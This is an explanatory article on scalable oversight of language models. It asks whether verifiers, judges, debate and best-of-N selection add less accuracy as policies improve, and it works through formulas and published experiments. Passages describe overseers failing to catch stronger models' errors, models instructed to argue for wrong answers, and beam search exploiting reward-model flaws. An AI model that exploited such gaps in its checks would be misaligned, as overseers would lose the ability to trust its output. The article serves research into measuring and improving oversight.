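# Does the value of AI oversight shrink as the overseen model grows more capable?

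## What does it mean for oversight to add value?

AI oversight means checking what an AI model produces, either to correct its answers before anyone relies on them or to train it to give better ones. Companies that build large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text) do both. During training, people or other models rate sample answers, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. After training, a second model may read the first one's answers and reject those that look wrong.

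The overseen model is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. The overseer evaluates the policy's answers. It can be a person, a reward model (which has learned to score answers as a human or a larger model would), a verifier that marks answers right or wrong, or a judge model that chooses between answers.

Oversight is easy when the work is easy to check. Someone who can't write a sorting program can still run one and see whether the list comes out in order. Scalable oversight is the harder problem of supervising work when the overseer struggles to tell good from bad. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites this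 definition alongside an older one from Amodei and colleagues (2016), which is more about how to align a model during training when human attention is limited.

Researchers have proposed several procedures, or protocols, for this.

- **Best-of-N**: the policy produces N answers to the same question and the overseer keeps the one it scores highest.
- **Debate**: two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, in the hope that a lie is hard to defend against an opponent who can expose it.
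- **Consultancy**: a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but nobody argues back.
- **Critique**: someone, or some model, writes an account of what is wrong with an answer, and a judge uses it to decide or the policy uses it to revise.

### Better than what?

Suppose a policy gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and a judge working alone gets 60%. When the judge sees the policy's answers and has the final say, accuracy is 88%. Oversight then adds 8 percentage points over the policy alone, and the policy's answers add 28 points over the judge alone. Both numbers are correct, and an abstract could report either as "the benefit".

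A third measure is the share of errors removed. The policy alone made 20 errors per hundred questions and the pair made 12, so oversight removed a net 40% of the errors. For example, the judge might accept 76 of the policy's 80 right answers (a true acceptance rate of 95%) and 8 of its 20 wrong ones (a false acceptance rate of 40%). On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so the judge would correct 12 answers and spoil 4.

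Whether oversight appears to add value can depend on the baseline. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But for the 171 effects that also had a score for the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. An earlier paper by the same team, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), calls beating the human alone "augmentation" and beating both "synergy". Many of the pooled studies are about collaboration rather than supervision, but the same comparisons apply to oversight. Augmentation is the wrong measure of whether a strong model still needs an overseer, because it leaves out how well the model does alone.

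Experiments on oversight itself also mix the baselines. Bowman and colleagues had non-experts answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a story they could not read, after hearing from models with access to it. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

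| Experiment | Overseer alone | Policy alone | Simpler protocol | Protocol under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2 | 57.2 | 65.6 (best-of-20) | 75.4 (human chats with model) |
| Bowman and colleagues, reading against the clock | 48.6 | 59.2 | 66.9 (best-of-20) | 76.8 (human chats with model) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | – | 78 (consultancy) | 88 (debate) |
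| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48 | – | 54 (consultancy) | 76 (debate) |

Bowman and colleagues summarised their result as a lead of about 10 points over the model. That lead is over best-of-20, in which a preference model had already picked the best of twenty chains of reasoning, so the baseline already included a form of oversight. The lead over the plain model is about 18 points. The overseer-alone scores are also open to question, because the researchers left out the best unaided participant on each task. They did so because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. The participant they left out on the exam questions had scored 84% without help, well above the average for people with help.

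The missing entries for Khan and colleagues matter more. The closest their experiment comes to a policy-alone score is the 92.5% that a judge model got with access to the full story. Debate raised a model judge's score 28 points above its unaided guesses but left it about 17 points below that figure. If the model is cooperative, debate is therefore a worse way to get correct answers than letting the model answer directly. Debate offers a different kind of value when the model might not be cooperative.

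Comparisons with a simpler protocol depend heavily on which protocol researchers choose. Consultancy became the usual choice after Julian Michael and colleagues used it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with the consultant arguing for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat this version of consultancy on every type of task they tested, but warned that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. The judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while the judge in consultancy hears it only half the time. When they compared debate with the judge answering unaided, on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate's advantage was small or absent.

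The remaining option is to believe whatever the policy says. When the policy chooses its own answers, this is the same as the policy-alone comparison, since a judge who always agrees with a policy that is right 80% of the time also scores 80%. The two scores can differ when researchers assign the answers. When the model that Kenton and colleagues used as consultant could choose its side, it chose correctly on 88% of questions where it had an article to quote from, 84% of questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. If it is instead assigned the wrong side half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%, which is easy to beat.

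Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argued that protocols should have to beat deference to a model that is mostly right and sometimes wrong, as it would be in real use. The simple protocols in their own two studies showed no overall advantage. They also reanalysed the data of Bowman and colleagues and suggested that part of the gain on exam questions might come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise going with the model. This strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning. In the worked example, the judge's 60% could come from knowing a fifth of the answers for certain and tossing a coin on the rest. If the policy is equally accurate on both kinds of question, deferring whenever unsure would then give 84%. Half of the 8-point gain would therefore require some knowledge that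 the policy lacks, but no skill at evaluation.

### Scoring the incentive instead of the accuracy

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think accuracy is the wrong measure of oversight. They imagine a protocol named OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. If the AI behaved this way, OpenTrust would be more accurate than any real protocol with a weak judge, even though it amounts to no oversight.

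Their alternative is the agent score difference, or ASD. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and record how strongly the judge ends up believing whichever answer the AI defended:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

If the judge gives a truthful AI a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. A judge who believes everything, as in OpenTrust, gives 1 in both cases, so the ASD is correctly zero. A positive ASD means the AI gets a higher score for honesty than for lying, which a developer wants if the judge's belief will be the reward in training.

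For their trial run, Sudhir and colleagues used a variant based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. The judge's own prior belief, without AI help, scored 1.24, and a single one-sided argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advocate, scored 0.28 to 0.37, so lying was rewarded nearly as much as honesty. The trial used one judge model and 100 questions, and the gap between debate and no help is small enough that it could easily look different on another dataset. The method also assumes that today's models lie competently when a researcher tells them to.

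ASD and gain measure different things. A protocol that strongly rewards truth, and so has a high ASD, can still add almost nothing today if the policy would have told the truth anyway. A protocol can also produce a sizable gain on today's questions through the judge's private knowledge, while giving the policy little reason to be honest on questions where the judge has no such knowledge.

### What "more capable" means

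Baseline accuracy is the share of tasks a policy gets right without an overseer. It is easy to confuse with absolute difficulty, which is how hard a task is across many models. A small model might solve a competition geometry problem on 1 attempt in 20, while a large model solves it on 19 in 20. The problem's absolute difficulty is the same in both cases, but an overseer could raise the small model's accuracy by up to 95 percentage points and the large model's by up to 5. Baseline accuracy can also be the same when difficulty differs. For example, a weak model on school arithmetic and a strong one on graduate physics might both be right 60% of the time. Oversight should be about equally valuable in those two cases if its value depends mainly on baseline accuracy, but not if it depends mainly on difficulty.

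Researchers also need to compare how capable different policies are, and they do this in at least three ways. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the pass rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct, and measured a question's difficulty by the average pass rate over many models. The pass rate is the most direct measure, but it requires an answer key and applies only to the questions in the test.

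Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, requires no testing, but it is only a rough guide to capability because models of the same size differ in training data and methods. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) trained one small policy against verifiers of between 270 million and 4 billion parameters. Larger verifiers generally gave better results, but not with every increase in size, and within one model family, going up to 1.5 billion parameters brought no extra gain.

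Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or about a 91% chance of winning. They measure skill at whichever game is being played. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, as a stand-in for general intelligence, though they conceded that the votes may partly reflect what people like. They gave each model separate ratings for evading oversight and for carrying it out, because greater general ability improves skill at a particular game only over part of the ability range. For example, a toddler loses every game of chess, and two superintelligent players always draw at noughts and crosses.

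In the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues, Elo measures how often the judge sides with a debater, so a debater can score well without being right. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, lower than its general ability would suggest, and guessed that models favour writing by models from their own family. A policy can therefore improve on one of these measures without improving on another. In the story experiments, the debaters are also "stronger" than the judge only because they have the text. A judge who copes with that advantage in information might not cope with a policy that reasons better.

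### Two reasons the gain might fall

The simplest explanation for a shrinking gain is that a more capable model leaves less room to improve. An overseer can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy to a policy that is right 80% of the time, and at most 5 to one that is right 95% of the time. If it removes 40% of the errors in both cases, the gain drops from 8 points to 2, even though the overseer is proportionally as effective as before. On this hypothesis, the gain shrinks because the policy has improved, which is no cause for alarm unless the few remaining errors are very serious.

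The other hypothesis is that a more capable policy makes errors that are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues tested the same verifier on wrong answers that a weaker and a stronger policy gave to mathematics problems. It accepted 32% of the weaker policy's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger one's. In this case oversight adds less because the overseer misses more errors, so the share of errors it removes should fall along with the gain in points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, adds that nearly all such rates come from fixed sets of answers. During training, the policy keeps changing in response to what the verifier rewards, so the real error rates could be higher, though direct measurements are lacking.

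Both hypotheses can be true at once, and a falling gain in points is consistent with either. The share of errors removed and the acceptance rates distinguish them better, but differences in task difficulty can still confound the comparison. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer than against one that the researchers had told to defend a wrong answer. They suspected that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, a policy may seem to grow more convincing partly because it now makes fewer errors on easy questions, leaving errors that are harder to judge.

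## How much would the gain shrink if the overseer judged equally well?

To calculate how much the gain would shrink just because there is less room for improvement, we can hold the overseer's two acceptance rates fixed and raise the policy's baseline accuracy.

### Filtering with a fixed overseer

Suppose a policy attempts the same problem many times and is right on a share p of its attempts. The overseer accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Out of all the attempts, a share pt are both right and accepted, while (1 − p)f are wrong but accepted anyway. If the user picks one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is right is

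$$\text{accuracy after filtering} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Statisticians call this quantity precision. Subtracting the baseline p leaves

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds, because the overseer then has nothing to choose between. The factor t − f is zero when the overseer accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

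Before filtering, there are p right answers for every 1 − p wrong ones, and afterwards there are pt for every (1 − p)f. The overseer therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, however accurate the policy is. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the odds triple. Tripling odds of 1:1 raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, but tripling odds of 19:1 raises it only from 95% to about 98%.

| Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Gain with only two attempts (points) |
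|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 23 | 29% | 8 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 13 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 | 62% | 8 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | 66% | 2 |

Setting the derivative of the gain to zero puts its peak at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{t/f}}$$

In the example, the gain peaks at 27 points, when the baseline is about 37%. With an overseer whose t/f is 9, it would peak at 50 points, at a baseline of 25%. Any useful overseer has t/f above 1, so the peak lies at a baseline below 50%. So once a policy gets more than half its attempts at a problem right, further improvement shrinks the gain even if the overseer judges as well as before.

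The same expression is used in medicine. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, asked how rare a disease must be before a positive test result quickly becomes less reliable. For a COVID-19 swab with t = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the threshold was a prevalence of 9.3% among the people tested. At that point the precision curve has a slope of 1, which is also the condition for the gain to stop growing, because a small rise in prevalence raises precision by the same amount.

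An overseer's usefulness here depends only on t/f, so an overseer can accept more of the right answers and still become less useful if f rises by a larger proportion than t. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by a Llama model from 2024. On competition mathematics, replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine (drawn from the eight with repeats) raised t from 0.931 to 0.955 and f from 0.507 to 0.534, so t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting can't fix an error that most voters share. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change raised t by 7% and cut f by a quarter, so t/f rose by about 43%.

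The gain formula also assumes that the policy can keep trying until the overseer accepts something. Iyengar derives a version for N attempts, which counts a problem as failed if the overseer rejects every answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt+(1-p)f$$

Here s is the share of all answers that the overseer accepts, and the term in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one. The last column of the table uses this version with N = 2. The gains are smaller and peak at a higher baseline, about 50%, but they still decline at high baselines. With a single attempt, filtering can only do harm, because the user has no other answer to use when the overseer rejects a right one. Iyengar found that filtering cut a coding agent's success rate on real software issues from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt per issue.

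### How to tell less room from worse judgement

While the gain in points falls from 25 to 3, the share of errors removed rises from 50% to 66%. Algebraically, the share is

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{p(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

and it climbs towards 1 − f/t, or two thirds in this example, as p approaches 1. The reason is that each rejected answer makes way for another answer from the same policy. The better the policy, the more likely the replacement is to be right.

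A gain that falls as the policy improves is therefore not evidence that the overseer's judgement is worse. If the share of errors removed also falls, t/f must have dropped, at least when all the attempts are at one problem or at problems of the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that gains from a fixed verifier peak with weak-to-medium policies. The formula predicts such a peak even if judgement stays the same, so the evidence that strong policies' errors are harder to catch has to come from the acceptance rates the study measured.

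The test only works in one direction, because the share of errors removed can rise while judgement gets worse. For example, if t/f drops from 3 to 2.5 as the baseline goes from 50% to 95%, the share still rises from 50% to 59%. Dividing the odds after filtering by the odds before is safer, because it gives t/f directly. An overseer that takes one policy from 80% to 88% and another from 95% to 97% removes 40% of the errors both times, but it multiplies the odds by 1.83 in the first case and 1.70 in the second, so its judgement is slightly worse on the stronger policy.

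None of this carries over to an overseer that overrides the policy instead of asking it to try again. The yes-or-no judge in the earlier example accepted 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and flipped the rest. That added 8 points to the accuracy of a policy that was right 80% of the time. With a policy that is right 95% of the time, the same judge corrects 3 answers per hundred and spoils 4.75, so accuracy falls by 1.75 points. The share of errors removed goes from 40% to minus 35%, although the judge is as discerning as before. The judge stops helping when the policy's baseline accuracy reaches about 92%, and above that it would do better to defer to the policy. In experiments where the judge gives the final answer, researchers need to look at the judge's acceptance rates.

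### Picking the best of several answers

Many overseers give scores instead of verdicts, and many answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to one problem follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the overseer's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality. On average, the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution lies m standard deviations above the mean, where m is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. If scores and quality are jointly normal, the answer that best-of-N keeps is only ρ times as many standard deviations above the policy's average quality, so

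$$\text{gain} = \rho \, \sigma \, m_N$$

For example, suppose the true quality of one model's essays has a standard deviation of 10 marks, and the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it. Choosing the highest-scored of four essays then gains about 5 marks, and choosing the highest-scored of sixteen gains about 9. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), which is about choosing answers to suit individual users, has the same formula but approximates m as a constant times the square root of log N.

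The average quality of the answers doesn't appear in the formula. A policy that improved every essay by 20 marks would not change the gain, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. A stronger policy can shrink the gain only by changing σ or ρ.

It could easily do both. The spread σ falls if answers bunch up near the top of the scale, or if training has taught the policy to give nearly the same answer every time. The correlation ρ falls if the remaining flaws are subtle enough for the overseer to miss. But ρ also falls for a purely mechanical reason. Suppose the overseer's score is the true quality plus random noise with standard deviation τ. Then

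$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

In the essay example, τ is about 17 marks. If a new model's essays vary by 5 marks instead of 10, and the grader is as noisy as before, ρ drops from 0.5 to 0.28. The gain from best-of-four drops from about 5 marks to 1.4, so halving the spread removes nearly three quarters of the gain. A lower correlation between score and quality is therefore weak evidence that the overseer has got worse. Comparing the size of its scoring errors is a better test.

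A 2026 theory of reward optimisation starts from the same picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat possible responses as independent normal draws, and treat optimisation as choosing among them with the help of M comparisons between pairs. A second quantity, K, limits how far the optimised policy may move from the original one. Leaving out a factor for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, they show that the gain can't exceed roughly

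$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log M)}$$

For best-of-N, the usual value of K is log N − (N − 1)/N. With N = 4, the ceiling is 1.13σ, a little above the 1.03σ that a perfect judge would get from normally distributed answers. The ceiling is proportional to the spread, but extra preference data raises it very slowly, because the square root of log M grows by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. By this reckoning, 500 times as much data would not make up for a policy whose answers vary half as much.

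To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to stand in for true human preferences, and trained much smaller reward models on its comparisons. They measured the best gain each smaller model could deliver on 128 new prompts. When the comparisons were noise-free, a curve in the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Plain log M did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest reward model), so the exact shape is less certain than the close fit suggests. All the responses came from one fixed policy, so the experiment supports the Gaussian picture in general but doesn't test what happens to σ as a policy gets stronger.

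Choosing between just two answers connects the scoring model to the filtering formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, prove that only pairs of unequal quality contribute to the gain from selection. If both answers are adequate, or neither is, the choice makes no difference. Compared with picking at random, the gain is

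$$\text{gain} = \frac{q}{2}\,J$$

where q is the share of pairs with one adequate and one inadequate answer, and J runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for always picking the adequate one. When the policy makes two independent attempts at a problem, q is 2p(1 − p). If the selector prefers an accepted answer to a rejected one and otherwise tosses a coin, J works out as t − f. The gain is then p(1 − p)(t − f), which is the numerator of the filtering formula. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, it is 15 points at a baseline of 50% and about 3 at 95%, because the share of pairs worth judging has dropped from 50% to 9.5%.

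Training depends on mixed results in a similar way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy learns by comparing several of its own answers to the same question. In this model, a noisy verifier improves the policy if t is greater than f and makes it worse if f is greater than t. The change slows towards zero as the policy nears 0% or 100% correct.

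The Gaussian formula relies on the shaky assumption that scores are as informative at the top of the range as in the middle. Best-of-N with a large N uses only the very highest scores. Iyengar compared picking the answer that an ensemble of verifiers scored highest with picking at random among the answers that a language-model judge accepted. On competition mathematics, the highest-scored answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for the random pick. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, against 46% to 49%. A single correlation can't describe both cases, so ρσm is best used to understand why a gain changes, not to forecast its size.

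### Why averages over mixed tasks mislead

All these formulas describe repeated attempts at one problem, so using a benchmark's average accuracy across hundreds of problems as p can misstate the gain. Suppose a policy always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, for an average accuracy of 50%. An overseer with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 accepts 90 of every 100 answers to the solvable problems and 30 of every 100 answers to the rest. Of those 120 accepted answers, 90 are right, so pooled precision is 75% and the formula gives a gain of 25 points.

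Resampling would gain nothing, because the answers on the solvable half were already right, and a rejected answer on the other half would only be replaced by another wrong one. The overseer would still sort the problems, which helps someone who can leave questions unanswered, since 75% of the accepted answers are right, but not someone who needs an answer to every question.

Problems in real benchmarks vary a good deal in how hard they are for a given model. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved 128 mathematics problems on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts at a problem would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

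The overseer's scores often depend on the problem as well as the answer. On the software issues, a verifier gave higher average scores to issues that the agent solved more often. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time across all issues, but 75% of the time when both answers were to the same issue. *Poolwise* (2026) found that attaching a different wrong prompt to an unchanged response moved reward models' scores about as much as changing the response did. In *Test-Time Personalization*, the correlation between score and true preference was positive when averaged across users but negative on a substantial fraction of individual queries, where best-of-N makes the answer worse.

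Pooling data across questions can produce a badly wrong estimate of an effect's size. Iyengar used a sample of GPQA questions to predict how much nine judge verdicts would improve on one when the policy had sixteen attempts. A calculation using a single pooled pair of acceptance rates predicted a gain of 7.3 points, but the actual gain was 3.3. A calculation that kept each question's own success rate and acceptance rates predicted the gain correctly.

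Published measures of the gain differ on this point:

- Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract a policy's accuracy from the verifier's precision, with both taken over a whole dataset. Their measure would show 25 points in the half-and-half example. They did find that it correlated with the improvement from up to ten real attempts, but predictions can correlate well with results and still be consistently too high.
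- Zhou and colleagues work out the accuracy of the accepted answers for each problem and then average, falling back on the unfiltered pass rate if the verifier rejects everything. Their measure would correctly show zero, although the acceptance rates they report alongside it pool answers from many problems.
- Iyengar also averages over problems, but counts a problem as failed when the verifier rejects every answer, which makes strict verifiers look worse.
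- Aouad and colleagues measure each gain against the average reward for the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't inflate it.

Mixed difficulty can also make the overseer's judgement seem to have worsened when it hasn't. If a weaker policy is right half the time on every problem, an overseer with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 raises its accuracy by 25 points and removes 50% of its errors. A stronger policy might always solve 80% of the problems, never solve 10%, and be right half the time on the last 10%, for a baseline of 85%. The same overseer can help only with that last 10%, so it raises accuracy by 2.5 points and removes 17% of the errors. The share of errors removed falls even though the overseer judges every answer as well as before. To rule this out, researchers have to compare acceptance rates on problems that each policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

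## Does the policy's competence matter more than the difficulty of the task?

Researchers usually test strong policies on hard problems, because such policies make too few mistakes on easy ones. If the overseer then does badly, the cause could be the difficulty of the problems or the competence of the policy. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a 72-billion-parameter verifier could find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. It scored 37.3 out of 100, down from 78.3 on an older benchmark. Their benchmark has olympiad-level problems and solutions by three of the leading models of 2025, while the older one has easier problems on average and solutions by weaker models. We can't tell from these scores alone how much of the drop comes from the harder problems and how much from the stronger models.

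### Two definitions of difficulty

To separate the policy's competence from the task's difficulty, researchers need a measure of difficulty that stays the same when the policy changes. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a measure that depends on the policy. They sampled 2,048 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics questions from a version of PaLM 2, a Google model, and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share of answers that were correct. They then compared best-of-N with beam search, in which a reward model scores partial solutions and the search continues only from the best ones.

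On the two easiest groups, giving beam search more attempts made the final answers worse, apparently because it exploited flaws in the reward model. On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

This definition suited their purpose of deciding how to spend computation on a question with a given model. But a question is "hard" here if PaLM 2 usually fails it, so difficulty and baseline accuracy are the same measurement, and we can't vary one while holding the other fixed.

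Zhou and colleagues instead averaged over many models. If policy i gets problem x right on a share p_i(x) of its attempts, and there are M policies, the problem's score is

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(x)$$

A high score means an easy problem. A problem with d = 0.75 keeps that score whether a weak or a strong policy attempts it, so researchers can compare policies on problems of the same difficulty, or compare easy and hard problems for the same policy. The scale does depend on which models go into the average. A problem that most models in this pool failed may be easy for models released since.

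### What difficulty changes

Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 that tested college-level knowledge, and 901 that tested reasoning in ordinary language. Each model then verified answers from all 15 models, including itself. The verifier received a problem and an answer but no answer key, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

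Verifiers accepted right answers more often on easier problems, but their rate of rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Both results held across the model families and all three subjects.

The likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. One problem was to find the probability that two bags of coloured balls would have the same contents after a pair of random swaps. A small Qwen model correctly answered one third, but GPT-4o, acting as verifier, calculated one fifth and rejected the answer. To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, which leaves most of them unexplained.

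Difficulty also affects how much a better verifier helps. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, the average of the verifier's two success rates (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, the average levelled off at around 65%, compared with the 50% that random guessing would give.

### What competence changes

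Comparing policies fairly is harder because a strong policy may make no mistakes on an easy problem. To measure how often verifiers rejected wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every policy got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per policy for each problem, and repeated the draw eight times. They did the same for right answers, using only the problems that every policy got right at least once.

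Verifiers accepted most right answers regardless of which model wrote them, and the rate rose towards 100% for the strongest policies. The share of wrong answers they rejected changed much more, falling steeply as policies got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The general pattern held in all three subjects and with nearly every verifier.

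Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right answers from both policies. Filtering can remove at most a share 1 − f/t of the errors, so the limits are

$$1-\frac{0.32}{0.95} \approx 66\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\frac{0.83}{0.95} \approx 13\%$$

No number of extra attempts would raise the second limit. Unlike the shrinking room for improvement, this is a real loss of effectiveness.

It is hard to say how much of the lost gain comes from having less room to improve and how much from worse detection, though. Suppose the weaker policy is right on 50% of its attempts and the stronger one on 80%, and filtering adds about 25 points for the weaker policy and 2 for the stronger. If the verifier had detected the stronger policy's errors as well as the weaker one's, filtering would have added 12 points. On that calculation, 13 of the 23 lost points come from having less room and 10 from worse detection.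 But if the weaker policy had kept its 50% accuracy and made errors as hard to detect as the stronger one's, the gain would have dropped to 3 points, so only about 1 lost point would be due to having less room. There is no single correct split, because either cause alone removes much of the gain that the other would have removed.

The appendices repeat parts of the experiment with other verifiers:

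- With Qwen3-235B, a model more than three times as large as any other open one in the study, both patterns held in mathematics.
- With two quite different verification prompts, both patterns again held in mathematics.
- With two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before giving a verdict, detection still fell as policies got stronger. But these models also rejected more wrong answers as problems got easier, in all three subjects.

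The result for reasoning models is an exception to the pattern in which task difficulty affects right answers and the policy's competence affects wrong ones. Although it appears in an appendix, this exception is important because most leading models now reason at length before they answer.

### How much selection gained

Zhou and colleagues also measured how these rates affect selection when GPT-4o filters each policy's 64 answers. In their main example, the 181 mathematics problems with d between 0.7 and 0.8, the gain from filtering was largest for weak-to-medium policies. Filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B by about three quarters, from 10.3 points to 2.5.

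This example is favourable. Across whole subjects, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of policies. In a separate comparison of a weak, a medium and a strong policy, the strong policy gained at most about 10 points, whether the verifier was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

The gain formula predicts a peak in any case, but GPT-4o's error detection also fell sharply on the 181 problems as the policies improved.

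Oversight can still help when the policy is already accurate. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time on its own and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers, which removed about a quarter of its errors. But GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it answered the questions itself, so filtering Qwen3-4B's answers was only 0.2 points more accurate than asking GPT-4o directly.

### Why would a strong policy's errors be harder to catch?

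Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak policies make errors that are easy to spot, while strong policies make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In one example, two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The right answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added up all of them, including those with odd sums, and concluded that the probability was 100%. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and worked out the right answer.

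GPT-4o, answering the same question, overlooked the case in which both people pick 2. The rest of its reasoning was consistent and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, even though it had just solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's answer. It had the ability to find the error, but it followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of solving the problem itself.

A larger test of the idea used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. Stronger policies made fewer of these errors. That fits the explanation, but the test is partly circular, because GPT-4.1-mini is itself a language model and is likely to find the errors that other language models can also find. It would be more convincing to edit the contradictions out of weak policies' answers and see whether verifiers then accept the edited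 answers.

Iyengar found a similar pattern when the overseer was a fixed set of tests. The policies wrote short programs, the tests decided which to accept, and a larger set of tests established which were correct. The fixed tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the more accurate ones generally had a larger share of their wrong programs accepted, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Persuasive writing can't influence tests, so it is not the whole explanation. A natural guess is that stronger models' programs tend to fail only on unusual inputs, which a short set of tests is likely to miss.

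### Worse judgement or a more lenient threshold?

Iyengar used 19 reward models to score mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With the same passing score for both policies, the larger policy's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller policy's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate passing score for each policy, so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. The reward models had given the larger policy higher scores for right and wrong answers alike, but they were no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

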